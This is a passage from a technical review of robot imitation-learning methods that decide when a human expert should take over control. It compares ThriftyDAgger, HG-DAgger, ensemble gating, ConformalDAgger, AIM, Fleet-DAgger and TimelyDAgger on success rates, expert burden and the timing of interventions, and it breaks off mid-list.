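| Novelty limit for takeover | The value that a share α of past novelty scores exceeds |
| Upper risk limit for takeover | The value that a share α of past risk scores exceeds |
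| Discrepancy limit for return | Mean discrepancy in the states where the expert acted, after training |
| Lower risk limit for return | Median of past risk scores |

The two takeover limits are the (1 − α)-quantiles of the novelty and risk scores from all the states the learner has visited so far. The discrepancy limit is probably strict, because the policy has just trained on the states used to calculate it and should make smaller errors there than elsewhere. A designer can change the typical length of an intervention by replacing the median with another quantile.

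With α = 0.01 and 1,000 past states, about ten states exceed the novelty limit and about ten exceed the risk limit. The robot would have requested help in 1% of states if the two groups were identical, and in 2%, twice the budget, if they did not overlap. If novelty and risk were unrelated, the groups would share only 0.1 states on average, so the total would be almost 20 states.

Hoque and colleagues set α to 0.01 for the ring task and measured a switching rate of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk. They describe both rates as approximately within the budget, but the two total 1.94% if no switch counts towards both. A user who can get help on only 1% of steps should therefore set α to 0.005.

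Even then, the actual rate can differ from the target. The limits are based on past states, and the learner may visit different ones after retraining. High scores also tend to come in runs. If the ten most novel states all came from one stretch of an episode, a takeover at its start would replace ten potential requests with one.

The budget also limits how often the robot calls the expert, but not how long the expert works after each call. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that α directly controls the expert's total burden only when switching takes much more time than the correction.

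### Why a quantile can't measure danger

When a limit is set at a quantile, which states exceed it depends only on the order of the scores. If every variance became a hundred times larger, the novelty limit would grow by the same factor and the same states would trigger a takeover. A quantile limit therefore avoids the problem that a fixed limit on variance means something different for each ensemble. It also means a rough risk estimate can be good enough, as long as it ranks the riskiest states highest.

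But the order of the scores doesn't show how dangerous the states are. Suppose that over their last 1,000 states, a nearly finished policy has risk scores between 0.001 and 0.02 and a poor policy has scores between 0.80 and 0.99. With α = 0.01, the risk limit triggers a request in about ten of those states for either policy. The nearly finished policy may call the expert at a risk of 0.02, while the poor one may keep control at 0.97. The poor policy also meets the risk condition for regaining control as soon as its risk drops below its own median, which could be 0.90.

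The user therefore has to choose an α that suits the policy's current skill. Cai and colleagues object that a manually chosen rate doesn't adjust as the robot improves. Hoque and colleagues suggest a higher α during training than in deployment, and a lower one at night, when fewer operators may be available. The night setting shows the conflict, because the robot's tasks are no safer at night.

Thananjeyan and colleagues instead compare the estimated probability of a violation with a fixed limit. If ThriftyDAgger used a fixed risk limit of 0.3, it would call the expert in every state under the example's poor policy and in no state under the good one. The requests would then reflect danger, but nobody could predict how many there would be. The estimates would also have to be accurate as probabilities, since a network that ranked every state correctly but put all the risks below 0.3 would never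 trigger a request.

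## Robot-gated and human-gated learning compared

The HG-DAgger driving study included no robot-gated method, but in the ThriftyDAgger paper Hoque and colleagues tested robot-gated and human-gated methods on the same manipulation tasks. They also tested an ensemble-only version of their method, which requests help when the networks disagree, and a risk-only version, which requests help based on the estimated risk of failure. The ensemble-only version is the closest these trials come to testing disagreement alone as a takeover signal.

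### Success rates on three tasks

In the simulated peg-insertion task with the ring and cylinder, every interactive method started from the same 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps, counting both the robot's steps and the expert's. The expert was a person at a keyboard, and the simulation paused for each of their commands. Behaviour cloning got 45 demonstrations to make up for receiving no corrections.

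The simulated block-stacking task followed the same plan but was harder, because both blocks started in random positions. In the physical task, a da Vinci surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs in a figure of eight, using only camera images. Training started from 25 demonstrations and ran for 1,500 steps. The table shows how often the finished policies succeeded without help.

| Method | Peg insertion | Block stacking | Cable routing |
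|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 52/100 | 12/15 |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 56/100 | 10/15 |
| Ensemble-only version | 49/100 | 31/100 | not run |
| Risk-only version | 49/100 | 8/100 | not run |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 40/100 | not run |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 3/100 | not run |
| Behaviour cloning | 24/100 | 5/100 | 0/15 |

Two equally good policies that succeed about half the time will differ by 14 or more successes in 100 trials each about one time in twenty. ThriftyDAgger's lead of 16 over HG-DAgger in peg insertion is slightly larger than that, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. HG-DAgger's lead of 8 over the ensemble-only version could easily be due to chance. In block stacking, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger are indistinguishable, but both beat the ensemble-only version by more than 20 successes, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference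 of two trials in cable routing is too small by itself to show that one method is better.

Across the two simulated tasks combined, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 125 of 200 trials, HG-DAgger in 113 and the ensemble-only version in 80. On these figures, the full robot gate did about as well as gating by a human expert, and a gate that used only disagreement did worse.

These calculations account only for chance variation in the test trials. For every interactive method, the recorded robot and expert actions add up to exactly one training run of 10,000 steps plus the demonstrations. A second run, with new random initial weights and slightly different choices by the person, could have produced a noticeably better or worse policy. The 2% figure for peg insertion therefore overstates how sure we can be that ThriftyDAgger is the better method.

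### Better timing or more data?

Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests are as informative as the interventions of a human who knows the task well. But the methods did not train on equal amounts of expert data. The published totals include the initial demonstrations, which have to come off first. ThriftyDAgger's total in peg insertion was 6,840 expert actions, of which 2,687 were demonstrations, leaving 4,153 from interventions. The same subtraction for the other methods, with 1,677 demonstrated actions in block stacking, gives these figures:

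| Method | Interventions, peg | Expert actions, peg | Interventions, blocks | Expert actions, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 153 | 4,196 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 201 | 2,858 |
| Ensemble-only version | 87 | 936 | 109 | 841 |
| Risk-only version | 60 | 2,555 | 37 | 1,922 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 85 | 1,263 |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 574 | 2,710 |

In peg insertion, ThriftyDAgger learned from 2.4 times as many corrective actions as HG-DAgger, so its better policy may be due more to the extra data than to when the expert took over. The same doubt applies to HG-DAgger's advantage over the ensemble-only version in block stacking, where the human supplied 3.4 times as many actions under HG-DAgger.

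The amount of data can't fully explain the results, though. In block stacking, SafeDAgger collected almost as many expert actions as HG-DAgger, but its policy succeeded 3 times, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger's. In peg insertion, behaviour cloning succeeded 24 times with about 1,300 extra demonstrated actions, while the ensemble-only version succeeded 49 times with 936 corrective actions. So disagreement picked out states worth correcting, and in peg insertion it matched the human-gated result, within sampling noise, with little more than half the data.

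In the table's peg insertion results, adding the risk estimate to the ensemble barely changed the number of interventions, at 84 against 87, but raised their average length from 11 actions to 49. ThriftyDAgger returns control only after the estimated risk falls, so the expert often stays in control through the difficult part of the task. Much of the benefit may come from this return rule, with the risk trigger adding less. Hoque and colleagues did not test this with a version that gave the expert control on disagreement alone but kept the risk condition for handing it back. In block stacking, however, the risk estimate made interventions both longer and more frequent.

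Cable routing comes closest to a fair test of timing because ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger collected similar numbers of corrective actions (347 and 301). But each method was tested in only 15 trials, too few to establish which one times takeovers better. Later studies, such as *TimelyDAgger*, give every method the same number of expert actions.

### What each gate costs the expert

By the ThriftyDAgger paper's formula, the burden on the expert is the number of interventions times the latency L, plus the number of expert actions. For peg insertion this gives

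ThriftyDAgger: 84L + 4,153
HG-DAgger: 124L + 1,705.

ThriftyDAgger interrupts the expert 40 fewer times but requires 2,448 more actions. The break-even latency is therefore about 61 steps (2,448 / 40), and ThriftyDAgger burdens the expert less only if switching takes longer than that per intervention. In a separate user study with the same task, participants took about two seconds per action, so 61 steps would be roughly two minutes. Switching might take an expert that long if they had to leave other work and walk to the robot, but not if they were already at the keyboard.

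The break-even latency is lower in the other tasks, at about 28 steps in block stacking and 11.5 in cable routing. The operator in the cable task performed about one action per second, so 11.5 steps is under 12 seconds.

But the formula does not count time spent watching, although HG-DAgger's expert must pay attention throughout training. If every step of attention counts, HG-DAgger uses the expert for all 10,000 steps of the training run, 1,705 spent acting and 8,295 spent watching. Its latency is then close to zero, since the expert is already paying attention.

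| Latency per intervention | ThriftyDAgger | Ensemble-only version | HG-DAgger, watching free | HG-DAgger, watching counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 4,153 | 936 | 1,705 | 10,000 |
| 10 steps | 4,993 | 1,806 | 2,945 | 10,000 |
| 100 steps | 12,553 | 9,636 | 14,105 | 10,000 |

Counting the time the expert spends watching the robot reverses the effect of latency. ThriftyDAgger now takes less of the expert's time than HG-DAgger if switching takes less than about 70 steps per intervention, which is also the average time the robot worked alone between requests. If switching to the robot and back takes as long as the gap between two requests, the expert has no time for other work in between and saves nothing by not watching. The ensemble-only version takes less of the expert's time than HG-DAgger up to a latency of 104 steps, though its policy was no better in peg insertion and clearly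 worse in block stacking.

Watching is probably less tiring than steering, so a step of watching may deserve less weight. If it counts as w steps of steering, with w between 0 and 1, and switching takes no time for either method, ThriftyDAgger takes less human effort once 1,705 + 8,295w exceeds 4,153, which happens at about w = 0.3. Few studies measure anything that would help to choose w. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matched its methods on the time people spent actively controlling the robot, which leaves out the time they spent attending to it.

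A robot gate can also require human attention that the totals omit. ThriftyDAgger's unaided test episodes could total as many as 8,750 steps over the peg-insertion run. If a person had to stand by a physical robot during tests on this scale, ThriftyDAgger could require more attention than HG-DAgger.

In block stacking, ThriftyDAgger made requests on 2.6% of the steps it controlled, exceeding its 1% request budget by even more than it did in peg insertion. The ensemble-only version stayed within the budget in peg insertion, at 0.96%.

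### Safety during training

The table compares how many practice runs each robot completed with the expert's help.

| Method | Peg insertion | Block stacking | Cable routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 83/83 | 124/125 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 76/86 | 111/120 | 19/21 |
| Ensemble-only version | 72/81 | 47/79 | not run |

Human gating did best in both simulated tasks, and its lead over ThriftyDAgger is unlikely to be due to chance in either. HG-DAgger failed in 1 of 208 runs and ThriftyDAgger in 19 of 206, although ThriftyDAgger's expert was in control for a much larger share of the time. A person watching can see that a run is going badly and finish the task themselves, whereas ThriftyDAgger's expert helps only when the gate triggers a takeover.

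Gating on ensemble disagreement alone was about as safe as the full gate in peg insertion but much less safe in block stacking, where 32 of 79 runs failed. Block stacking was difficult for every method because of its symmetries and small target area, and the disagreement-only gate left the robot in control for 92% of the steps.

In these simulated tasks, a run counts as failed if it reaches the 175-step limit without success, whether the robot knocked something over or just hesitated too long. The figures therefore show that more runs succeeded with the human gate, but not that it prevented more damage.

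Safety after training depends on whether the gate still detects when the policy is about to fail. With expert help available, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger each completed 20 of 20 peg-insertion trials, the ensemble-only version 18, SafeDAgger 17, the risk-only version 12 and LazyDAgger 11. Even a perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of over 10%. The risk-only gate requested help only 12 times in its 20 trials, and 8 of those trials failed. A risk estimate that doesn't check for unfamiliar states can evidently miss many failures. Disagreement seems more useful here than the training results suggest, since the ensemble-only version came close to a perfect score with fewer expert actions than ThriftyDAgger (237 against 426).

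### An independent comparison with less favourable results

Ensemble gating required less of the expert than human gating in both of Hoque and colleagues' simulated tasks. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found the opposite in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, where they used HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger as baselines for their own method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS).

A robot using UPS samples ten possible plans and predicts the outcome of each with a learned model of the world. A vision-language model then compares the outcomes with the user's instruction. If exactly one kind of outcome fits, the robot acts. If several might fit, it asks the user a question, such as which of two bins to use. It requests a physical correction only if none of the plans would do the task. Yuan and colleagues calibrated the confidence cut-off for a possible fit on labelled examples, so that the outcomes that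 pass it should include all the correct options at least 85% of the time.

They measured the share of each run's steps that a human controlled, averaged over the runs.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block in a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger used more human control than HG-DAgger in all three tasks, and more than four times as much in block insertion. This is probably because the demonstrations for every task contained two good ways of acting, such as using the left or the right bin. Having two good options can raise an ensemble's disagreement even when nothing is wrong, while a person watching the robot would let it continue. The gap also depends on the disagreement threshold, since a looser one would have produced fewer takeovers.

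Yuan and colleagues then retrained the policies with the same number of intervention trajectories for each method. In the cup task, the original policy had succeeded in 14 of 40 trials. After retraining, EnsembleDAgger's policy succeeded in 18 and HG-DAgger's in 21, a difference too small to show which method is better. An equal number of trajectories also doesn't guarantee an equal number of expert actions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intervention timing.

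UPS succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, but most of its lead came from choosing among plans and asking the user questions while the robot ran. It succeeded in 30 before any retraining, so the corrections added 4 successes, compared with 4 for EnsembleDAgger and 7 for HG-DAgger. Its figures also understate human effort, because each question to the user counts as a single step of intervention.

These results are consistent with the block-stacking trials. Ensemble disagreement is a weaker guide than human judgement to when the expert should take over if a task has several good actions or requires precision, and both are common in manipulation.

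### One person and three robots

Human gating is a reasonable choice when an expert supervises a single robot and has no other work to do. It is harder to justify when the expert supervises several robots and has to divide their attention. While correcting one robot, the expert may not notice that others are stuck.

Hoque and colleagues tested this with ten participants, some of whom had no experience of robotics. Each supervised three simulated robots doing the peg-insertion task, using four methods in random order, for 350 steps per method. Under the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. If several robots needed help at once, the robots waited in a queue. Under HG-DAgger, participants had no game and watched all three robots on video, taking over when they saw fit.

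| Average per participant | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger | LazyDAgger | SafeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by the robots | 9.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Interventions | 7.9 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 22.1 |
| Expert actions | 179 | 198 | 220 | 234 |
| Card pairs found | 33.0 | no game | 20.9 | 17.7 |
| Steps each robot spent waiting | 25.8 | not reported | 37.1 | 38.4 |

The robots completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger (9.2 versus 5.1), even though participants intervened less often and also had a game to play. The number completed varied between participants by about 2 in either direction. If those spreads are standard deviations, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

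Under HG-DAgger's human gating, the robots performed slightly more actions on their own than under ThriftyDAgger (834 against 793) but completed far fewer tasks. They probably lost time pushing at wedged rings or missing grasps while the participant was busy elsewhere or hadn't noticed. Participants acted on only 57% of the steps, which suggests that they had enough time overall but had difficulty knowing which robot to help and when.

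ThriftyDAgger also took less of the participants' time. They spent an average of 365 seconds steering robots and were otherwise free. HG-DAgger required their attention for the whole session, which lasted 793 seconds, partly because the simulator ran more slowly when it showed three robots at once. HG-DAgger took about 155 seconds of attention per completed task, compared with 40 for ThriftyDAgger.

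In a survey afterwards, participants rated mental demand and frustration, each on a scale from 1 to 5, lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found keeping track of three robots cumbersome, and under SafeDAgger they felt that the robots kept signaling for help in nearly identical situations.

However, two robot-gated methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, did not outperform human gating. SafeDAgger's constant interruptions led to fewer completed tasks, and LazyDAgger only matched human gating. The study had no ensemble-only condition, so it can't show how much of ThriftyDAgger's success was due to disagreement. It measured how many tasks people and robots completed together, not how good a policy the corrections would have produced.

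### How many robots one person can serve

A rough upper limit on the number of robots per person follows from the peg-insertion totals. If a robot works alone for R steps between requests, and each request takes the expert L + I steps to switch and to act, one person can keep up with at most

1 + R / (L + I)

robots. The ensemble-only version worked alone for about 104 steps at a time and needed 11 expert actions per request. With a latency of 10 steps, the limit is six robots. For ThriftyDAgger, with 70 steps alone and 49 expert actions, it is just over two. The long interventions that may have improved ThriftyDAgger's policy thus reduce the number of robots one person can look after. In practice the limits are lower, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals and robots have to queue.

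Once there are more requests than people, the gate also has to rank the robots. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this with N robots that share one policy and M human supervisors. At every step, a program gives each robot a priority score and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. They measure the result by the return on human effort,

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time),

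averaged over possible runs. The reward is 1 for each completed task, and human time includes both steering robots and resetting those that have failed. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

Suppose 10 people supervise 100 robots, which complete 800 tasks using 39,900 steps of human time. Human time is measured in hundreds of steps in the experiments, so the return is 0.1 × 800 / (1 + 399) = 0.2. If the robots complete the same number of tasks with 19,900 steps of human time, the return is 0.4.

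This measure leaves out time spent watching the robots, and Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors always know what is going on and can move between robots instantly. Because it is a ratio, it can also be high simply because a fleet rarely asks for help. In one of their tests, ranking robots by uncertainty alone produced a high ratio early on despite very few completed tasks, apparently because the robots had requested almost no help.

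### Disagreement in a fleet of 100 robots

The main experiments used 100 simulated robots and 10 programs acting as supervisors. The tasks were making a humanoid run, making a four-legged robot walk and turning a cube in a robot hand. One of the baselines, Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, prioritizes robots whose ensembles disagree most, then robots that have failed and need a reset. Hoque and colleagues' own method resets failed robots first, after an initial period of leaving them idle, and then ranks the others by disagreement and the estimated risk of a new failure. Its return on human effort was higher than the baselines' in all three tasks, by a factor of up to 8.8.

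After training, they ran the policies for another 10,000 steps with no help except resets and counted the completed tasks.

| Method during training | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random priorities | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Fleet-DAgger's own method | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

Help guided by ensemble disagreement produced a worse policy than random help in two of the three tasks. However, as with ThriftyDAgger, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the amount of help from the effect of its timing. Hoque and colleagues matched the amount of random help to the human time their own method used, while the ensemble gate had a fixed threshold and may have requested less. The gate also gave failed robots the lowest priority, so they could sit idle instead of practising.

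In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms that pushed blocks. The new method slightly outperformed the baselines. The Fleet-EnsembleDAgger baseline used no ensemble in this test because the arms chose among four discrete pushing actions, and for such tasks it uses the uncertainty of a single classifier's output. The result is therefore not direct evidence about disagreement between networks.

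Intervention length also mattered. In the simulations, a minimum intervention of 5 steps gave the best return. Supervisors who could leave after 1 step sometimes left too early, and those who had to stay for 20 or more kept helping after they were no longer needed, while other robots waited. Long interventions may also teach less per action, because they turn into ordinary demonstrations. This is a reason to doubt that ThriftyDAgger's 49-action interventions would suit a large fleet.

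Li and colleagues, in their Reward-DAgger experiments, use the same name for a different quantity:

success rate with help available / (1 + share of episodes with an intervention).

A robot that always succeeds but calls for help every time scores 0.5, and so does a robot that never calls for help and succeeds half the time. The two formulas weight help so differently that their values can't be compared with each other.

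Li and colleagues also tried ThriftyDAgger as a baseline on a real robot arm with a large pretrained policy. Two rounds of training raised autonomous successes only from 39 to 42 in 80 trials over four tasks. The gate often triggered requests for help during runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds. ThriftyDAgger's good results with small networks therefore may not carry over to large pretrained policies.

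### Watching as a separate job

None of the Fleet-DAgger experiments included a human-gated method. Hoque and colleagues argue that people get tired and can't concentrate on many robots at once, and the three-robot study supports this. Human gating is still used with groups of robots, however. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a version of HG-DAgger in which operators watch several robots and their corrections train one shared policy.

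Separating the job of watching robots from the job of correcting them can make human supervision more practical. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people look after twelve physical robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets them and signals when one needs help, while a trained teleoperator corrects them from a fixed station. A predictive model can also trigger a takeover. The final policies succeeded in 80 to 95% of trials on four tasks, though this reflects the whole system, which also trains on useful parts of the robots' own runs.

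The estimated burden of human gating falls a good deal if one person watches several robots. With twelve robots, each robot's share of the watching in a 10,000-step run is about 830 steps. Adding HG-DAgger's 1,705 expert actions in peg insertion gives roughly 2,500 steps before counting switching time, well below ThriftyDAgger's 4,153. This assumes that someone watching twelve robots notices trouble as reliably as someone watching one, but some participants struggled with three, which suggests otherwise. However, physical robots need somebody nearby to reset them anyway, so part of the watching may add no extra work.

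The two kinds of gate can also work in sequence. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), the robot's monitor predicts when something may be going wrong and alerts a person, who decides whether to take over. A false alarm therefore requires only a quick look instead of causing an unnecessary intervention. The person doesn't have to watch robots that are doing well, but won't see a failure that the monitor misses.

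## Thresholds that adapt and the timing of takeover

The best threshold may change as the learner improves, so ConformalDAgger and the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) adjust the gate during training. Neither needs an ensemble. Timing is a separate problem from detection, because even a gate that detects every failure can trigger takeover too early or too late to collect useful data.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

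The networks in the ensemble change every round, so a fixed threshold for their disagreement can become too high or too low. Cai and colleagues show both errors in a driving simulator. While the learner was a novice, a car ahead turned suddenly and the expert thought a takeover was necessary, but disagreement stayed below the threshold. Later, disagreement exceeded the threshold on a curve that the learner could already handle.

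A change in the expert's behaviour is harder to detect. Suppose all the demonstrations put a cup on the left of a table, and the expert now wants it on the right. Every network in the ensemble learned from the old demonstrations, so they all output a move to the left and doubt stays low. The robot's observations haven't changed, so only the expert's new actions can reveal the mistake. In contrast, a change in the task, such as a new camera position, might raise doubt in every state, and a fixed limit would then trigger takeovers all the time.

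Recalibrating the threshold isn't always an improvement, though. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) measures how far each visited state is from the nearest states the expert has labelled. It sets a threshold once, at a quantile of the distances the first policy produces, and keeps it. As labelled data accumulate, fewer states exceed the threshold, so requests become rarer. Recalculating the quantile during training kept the request rate roughly constant. ThriftyDAgger's quantile limits have the same drawback. A fixed threshold works better for distance than for doubt because a distance between states means the same thing after the policy retrains.

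A threshold can also respond to whether the learner was right. In *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic et al., 2025), the robot shows its planned action when it is uncertain, and the teacher accepts or rejects it. The algorithm uses these answers to estimate at which levels of uncertainty the robot fails, then moves the threshold towards a target the user has chosen, such as requesting help before 90% of failures. It also makes some requests at random, since it would otherwise have no data on mistakes made at low uncertainty. This method suits a robot that chooses among skills such as grasping and inserting, but not one that issues steering commands 30 times a second, because a teacher cannot approve each command.

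### Adjusting uncertainty from the expert's actions

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConformalDAgger, a method for experts who change how they do a task. It puts an interval around each action the robot proposes, and widens or narrows the interval depending on how often the expert's actions fall outside it. The robot requests help when the interval is wider than a threshold τ.

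For a single action component, let q be the distance from the proposed action to the edge of the interval. If the expert acts, the update is

new q = q + (γ / p) × (miss − α),

and if the expert doesn't act, q stays the same. Here miss is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, α is the target share of misses, γ is a step size, and p is the probability that the expert acts at that step. The full method keeps separate values of q for the two sides of the interval and for each component.

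With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, a miss widens q by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, so q settles where about one in ten expert actions falls outside the interval. Dividing by p makes each correction five times as large, which compensates for the expert giving no feedback on four out of five steps.

The expert can intervene at the robot's request or on their own initiative, and the method depends on the unrequested interventions. A robot with a narrow interval makes no requests, so without them it would get no feedback showing that the interval is too narrow, and someone still has to watch the robot to some extent.

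The width of ConformalDAgger's interval depends on recent misses, not on the robot's current state, so it doesn't measure doubt and can't be used to detect that the next state is unfamiliar.

### What the coverage guarantee promises

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the share of misses can be from α. With a constant step size, it is

|share of misses − α| ≤ (B + γ / p) / (γT),

where T is the number of steps, B is the largest possible error and p is now the lowest probability of feedback at any step. The bound shrinks towards zero as T grows, so in the long run the interval misses the expert's action at the chosen rate. This holds for any sequence of states and expert actions, which is why the expert can change strategy at any time.

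On short runs the bound can be useless. With B = 1 and the values above, the bound is 105/T, so after 200 steps it allows a gap of over 50 percentage points. Raising γ to 0.1 reduces the allowed gap to 7.5 points, but a single miss then widens q by 0.45. In the simulated experiments, episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and q returned to its starting value before each one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is asymptotic while real robot runs are finite.

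The proof also averages over the random arrival of feedback. On an individual run, the expert might give no feedback for a long time, and a wrong interval would stay wrong during that time. The proof also assumes that, in a given state, the chance of feedback doesn't depend on whether the learner is wrong. But people tend to step in because the robot is wrong, so misses would be overrepresented in the feedback. That would make the intervals too wide and the robot too quick to request help, which is safer than the opposite error.

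Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only how often the interval contains the expert's action. A very wide interval contains almost any action, good or bad. The misses could also all happen during one grasp, where they matter most, while average coverage still meets its target. So the guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot will complete the task, avoid damage or request help in time.

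### Results when the expert changed strategy

The simulated task was to carry a cup to a goal, with a program as the expert. The program moved the goal in the fifth of 15 episodes and gave uninvited feedback on a random 20% of steps. Before the change, the expert acted on about 20% of steps. In the fifth episode, this rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger and 30% with EnsembleDAgger, and ConformalDAgger's learner adapted to the new goal faster. LazyDAgger called the expert more often than ConformalDAgger. ConformalDAgger's share of misses peaked at 0.4 and settled at about 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4.

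ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed about equally well when the expert kept the same goal and when only the robot's starting position changed. ConformalDAgger's advantage therefore seems specific to changes in the expert. Ensemble disagreement did no worse than ConformalDAgger with the unfamiliar states it is meant to detect.

ConformalDAgger still requires the designer to set a threshold, τ. In the sensitivity tests of *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, a threshold of 0.03 made both methods request help 70 to 80% of the time in the first episode, before the goal changed. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger failed to detect the new goal. ConformalDAgger adapted well at values from 0.03 to 0.15, so its threshold needs less careful tuning.

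In a physical test, a human expert first taught a robot arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger requested much more help after the switch, and its retrained policy made a clearer zigzag than those of EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger. But Zhao and colleagues judged the zigzags by eye. Their "EnsembleDAgger" also took three samples from a single diffusion policy instead of using separately trained networks, so the test provides little evidence about a true ensemble.

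### A score trained to predict takeovers

AIM replaces doubt with a learned score, Q(s, a), which should be high when an expert would take over if the learner took action a in state s. Cai and colleagues train it in two ways:

1. In states the expert has labelled, training pulls the score of the expert's action towards −1. It pulls the score of the learner's current action towards +1 if the squared distance between the two actions is above a limit ε.
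2. For every recorded step, training also pulls the score towards 0.99 times the highest score available in the next state. High scores therefore spread back to the states that lead up to a disagreement, so the robot can request help before it happens.

The expert watches the first two runs and steps in when necessary. After that, the robot requests help when the score of its proposed action exceeds a limit, and resumes control once the squared distance between its action and the expert's is at most ε.

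AIM's first training rule resembles SafeDAgger's classifier, because both learn from the discrepancy between the learner and the expert. The look-ahead is new and seems essential. Without it, AIM's success rate in the driving test fell from 82% to 57%, about the same as that of the ensemble methods.

Cai and colleagues set AIM's takeover limit so that 5% of the states the learner has visited on its own score above it. They say that requests become rarer because scores fall as the learner improves, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the limit falls along with the scores, as ThriftyDAgger's limits do. Requests can still become rarer because the stored states include many from early training, and a better learner visits fewer of the high-scoring ones. After 2,000 training steps, AIM requested help on a simple test road only near traffic cones and a roadblock. After 4,000 steps, it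 requested none, while ThriftyDAgger still requested help near both obstacles.

### Where the 40% gain comes from

Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency", but no humans took part. The expert in the driving test was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps, and during the first two runs it took over whenever the discrepancy was too large. They say that human experiments take a long time and vary a lot, and list the lack of them as a limitation.

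Each method could use the expert for up to 2,000 steps. Steps on which the expert acted counted for all methods, but steps spent watching counted only for human-gated methods. In the second task, the learner had to find its way through a series of doors in a small grid world.

| Method | Success, driving | Expert actions, driving | All training steps, driving | Success, grid | Expert actions, grid |
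|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 1,900 | 7,700 | 63% | 400 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 9,500 | 42% | 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 2,000 | 3,600 | 38% | 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger | 61% | 900 | 2,000 | 20% | 200 |

The 40% figure seems to come from the driving test, where AIM's success rate was 41% higher than ThriftyDAgger's (0.82 versus 0.58). That gap is much larger than the variation between the five training runs averaged for each method. The two methods used almost the same number of expert actions in that test, so AIM learned a better policy from about the same amount of expert help. In the grid world, AIM used a fifth as many expert actions as ThriftyDAgger.

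AIM's lead over HG-DAgger depends on how one counts human time. In the driving test, HG-DAgger used fewer than half as many expert actions as AIM, but it reached the limit on human time after 2,000 steps of practice because watching counted in full. If watching counted for less than acting, HG-DAgger would have had more practice within the same limit.

The simulated expert may also have favoured AIM, since its takeovers followed the discrepancy rule that AIM's score is trained to predict. Real people seem to use a different rule. In *Q-OIL*, progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed in the steps before a takeover, but the robot's individual actions just beforehand scored about as well as at other times. *Q-OIL* also ranked six learning algorithms using simulated supervisors. A supervisor that reacted to stalled progress gave exactly the same ranking as real people, while one that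 reacted to poor individual actions agreed with them less well. Those tests used robot arms, and a driver about to hit a roadblock may react to a single action. Still, nobody has shown that AIM's score, which so far imitates a program's takeovers, can predict a person's.

### Detecting a failure and timing the takeover

A gate can correctly predict that a run will fail and still call the expert at a bad time for learning. Suppose a robot can do everything in a 150-step task except a 30-step grasp that starts at step 80, and the expert finishes the task after each takeover. With a budget of 3,000 expert actions, takeovers at step 0 yield 20 demonstrations, with the grasp making up 20% of the data. Takeovers at step 80 yield about 43 demonstrations, with the grasp making up 43%. If the expert takes over after the robot has knocked the object away, the demonstrations teach the robot how to recover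 the object but not how to grasp it correctly the first time.

*TimelyDAgger* reports a direct test of this effect. A simulated robot had to open a drawer, then grasp and place an object that lay in an unfamiliar pose. The researchers collected data with the expert taking over at one of six fixed steps, then retrained copies of the same policy on equal numbers of expert actions. The retrained policies succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80. Since only the timing differed, this is strong evidence that timing can matter a great deal, though it comes from a single task.

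The best time for the expert to take over for learning isn't necessarily the safest. In a simulator, letting the robot approach the difficult part alone does no harm. If a late request for help could damage the robot, an earlier takeover may be worth some redundant data.

### Learning the timing from the expert's first moves

TimelyDAgger requests help when internal features of the policy differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. It then adjusts its threshold according to the expert's first few actions after a takeover:

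- If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, and the threshold goes down.
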